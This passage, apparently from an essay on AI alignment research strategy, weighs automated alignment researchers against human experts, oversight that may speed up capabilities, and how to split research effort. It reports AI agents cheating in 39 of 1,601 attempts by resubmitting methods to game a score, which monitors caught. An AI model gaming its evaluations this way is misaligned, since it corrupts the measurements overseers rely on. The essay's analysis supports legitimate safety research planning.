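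For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and usually reduced the fault in longer simulated conversations.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, allowing them up to eight hours each. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a person.

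The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the people couldn't. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of three points, the highest would typically be about eight points too high. The unseen benchmark guards against this, since nobody used it to pick the leading method. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the people closed 20%, but the people's figure is an average over six people's methods. The agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human proposal.

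In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This result is less convincing than the benchmark tests because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of simulated audit that produced the score.

All this depends on having a trustworthy score. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had benchmarks, and they warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that people are bad at judging. In the first version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works. In the later version, they dropped "reliably" from the title and called the benchmarks only proxies for misbehaviour in real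 use.

The invented starting dates show why automation would help strategic advice least. Suppose agents make the search for methods ten times faster, but testing whether a method works takes as long as before.

| Domain | Search before | Checking | Old lead time | New lead time | New latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 months | 2 months | 12 months | 3 months | Late 2025 |
| Science | 18 months | 18 months | 36 months | about 20 months | Spring 2026 |
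| Strategic advice | 12 months | 60 months | 72 months | about 61 months | Late 2024 |

Coding's lead time falls by 75% and strategy's by only 15%. Strategy still has to start first, now almost a year and a half before science instead of one year.

Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem in alignment research. Some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so each test would take far longer than half an hour. Safety could therefore improve more slowly than capability. They suggest training a model to forecast which experiments will succeed, so that researchers run only the most promising ones. Outcome prediction would shorten the lead times of other methods.

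Another hope is that AI systems trained on easy tasks will generalise to hard ones. For example, Bowkis and colleagues describe training a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it learns to design better ones. But nobody could confirm that it had learned this without a way to judge the new tests, which researchers still lack.

Monitors confirmed that the agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the monitors could check the agents' actions against written rules and a known scoring system. Spotting a subtly slanted argument about strategy would be much harder.

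### The objection that better oversight speeds up AI

Someone could accept all these calculations and still object to the research. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* argues that much of it amounts to capabilities research, because a method that lets people train AI on work they can't judge also lets companies build systems that do such work. The post's example is an AI chief executive, which its author thinks nobody should be building. The author wants researchers to instead make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people feel competent to judge, and to seek broad agreement against going further.

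If that is right, it counts most against work on strategic advice. Directors who can't tell whether an AI system's plan is sound have a good reason not to follow it. A convincing method of evaluation would remove that reason, and if the method were wrong, the directors would be worse off.

One respondent to the post argues that the danger comes from the models' capabilities, whatever jobs people give them. The respondent expects developers who keep building more capable models, but train them only on results they can measure, to get systems that are very good at manipulating those measurements. The respondent would rather stop developers from building such models than discourage research on supervising them. The author replies that the two aims are compatible, because a society worried enough to achieve one would probably achieve the other.

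Another commenter goes further, arguing that companies will want better-than-human training signals as soon as these become feasible, so safety researchers needn't supply them and should work on something else. This is again a point about neglect. It is most persuasive for code review, where companies are already paying, and weaker for faults that customers don't notice.

A third reply is that making AI safe at simple tasks also makes it more useful. The author concedes that making better use of scarce human feedback, as the post recommends, does so too, but says the difference is whether people try to do modest things properly first.

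The author's main worry, added later, is circularity. If a system counts as safe because an AI assistant helped people check it, someone first has to show that the assistant is safe. The post suggests partly avoiding this by deploying a system only if unaided people and AI-assisted people both judge it safe, so that a bad assistant can't get a system approved on its own. If unaided people miss 30% of dangerous systems and assisted people miss 20%, and their errors are independent, both miss only 6%. Requiring both approvals also causes more false alarms, since two independent checks that each wrongly reject 10% of safe systems together reject 19%. The rule works only where unaided people can judge at all, so it offers little protection for plans like the one for Brazil.

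The objection therefore applies to how people use a method as well as to whether they should develop it. For example, a debate protocol slows deployment when it helps an inspector reject bad plans, but may speed it up when used as a training reward.

### Dividing effort when the order is uncertain

A funder who doesn't know which domain will fail first can give each one a weight:

weight = harm from undetected errors × chance that extra work prevents it × share that nobody else would do.

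Uncertainty about the order affects the middle term. Suppose extra work has a 42% chance of preventing the harm if evaluation of strategy fails late, and a 12% chance if it fails early. If the probability of late failure is 60% and that of early failure is 40%, the weighted average is 30%.

If every doubling of effort in a domain adds the same benefit before weighting, the best division gives each domain a share in proportion to its weight. With invented numbers:

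| Domain | Harm | Chance of preventing it | Not done anyway | Weight | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 18% |
| Science | 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 34% |
| Strategic advice | 8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.68 | 48% |

If the harm in strategy were 2 instead of 8, its share would fall to 19% and science's would rise to 53%. The formula can't be used to decide whether to spread effort at all, because its assumption about doubling always gives every domain a share. But it shows that priorities can depend more on harm and neglect than on which limit comes first.

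Research organisations can also diversify within a domain. In *Sequent*, Irving, Alex HT and colleagues plan a portfolio of theoretical and experimental projects, each of which could fail. Five independent projects with a 20% chance of success each have a 67% chance of at least one success. If all five can succeed only if a shared assumption is true, and that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, each project would need a 40% chance of success when it is true to keep its overall chance at 20%. The chance of at least one success would then fall to 46%. A portfolio containing only variations on debate would have this weakness.

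Some work costs little to start now but cannot be sped up later, even with more money or AI labour. A three-year record of forecasts, for example, takes three years to collect. A funder who doubts that strategic advice will be the first domain where human evaluation fails could still pay advisers today to write down their forecasts, their reasons and the options they rejected.
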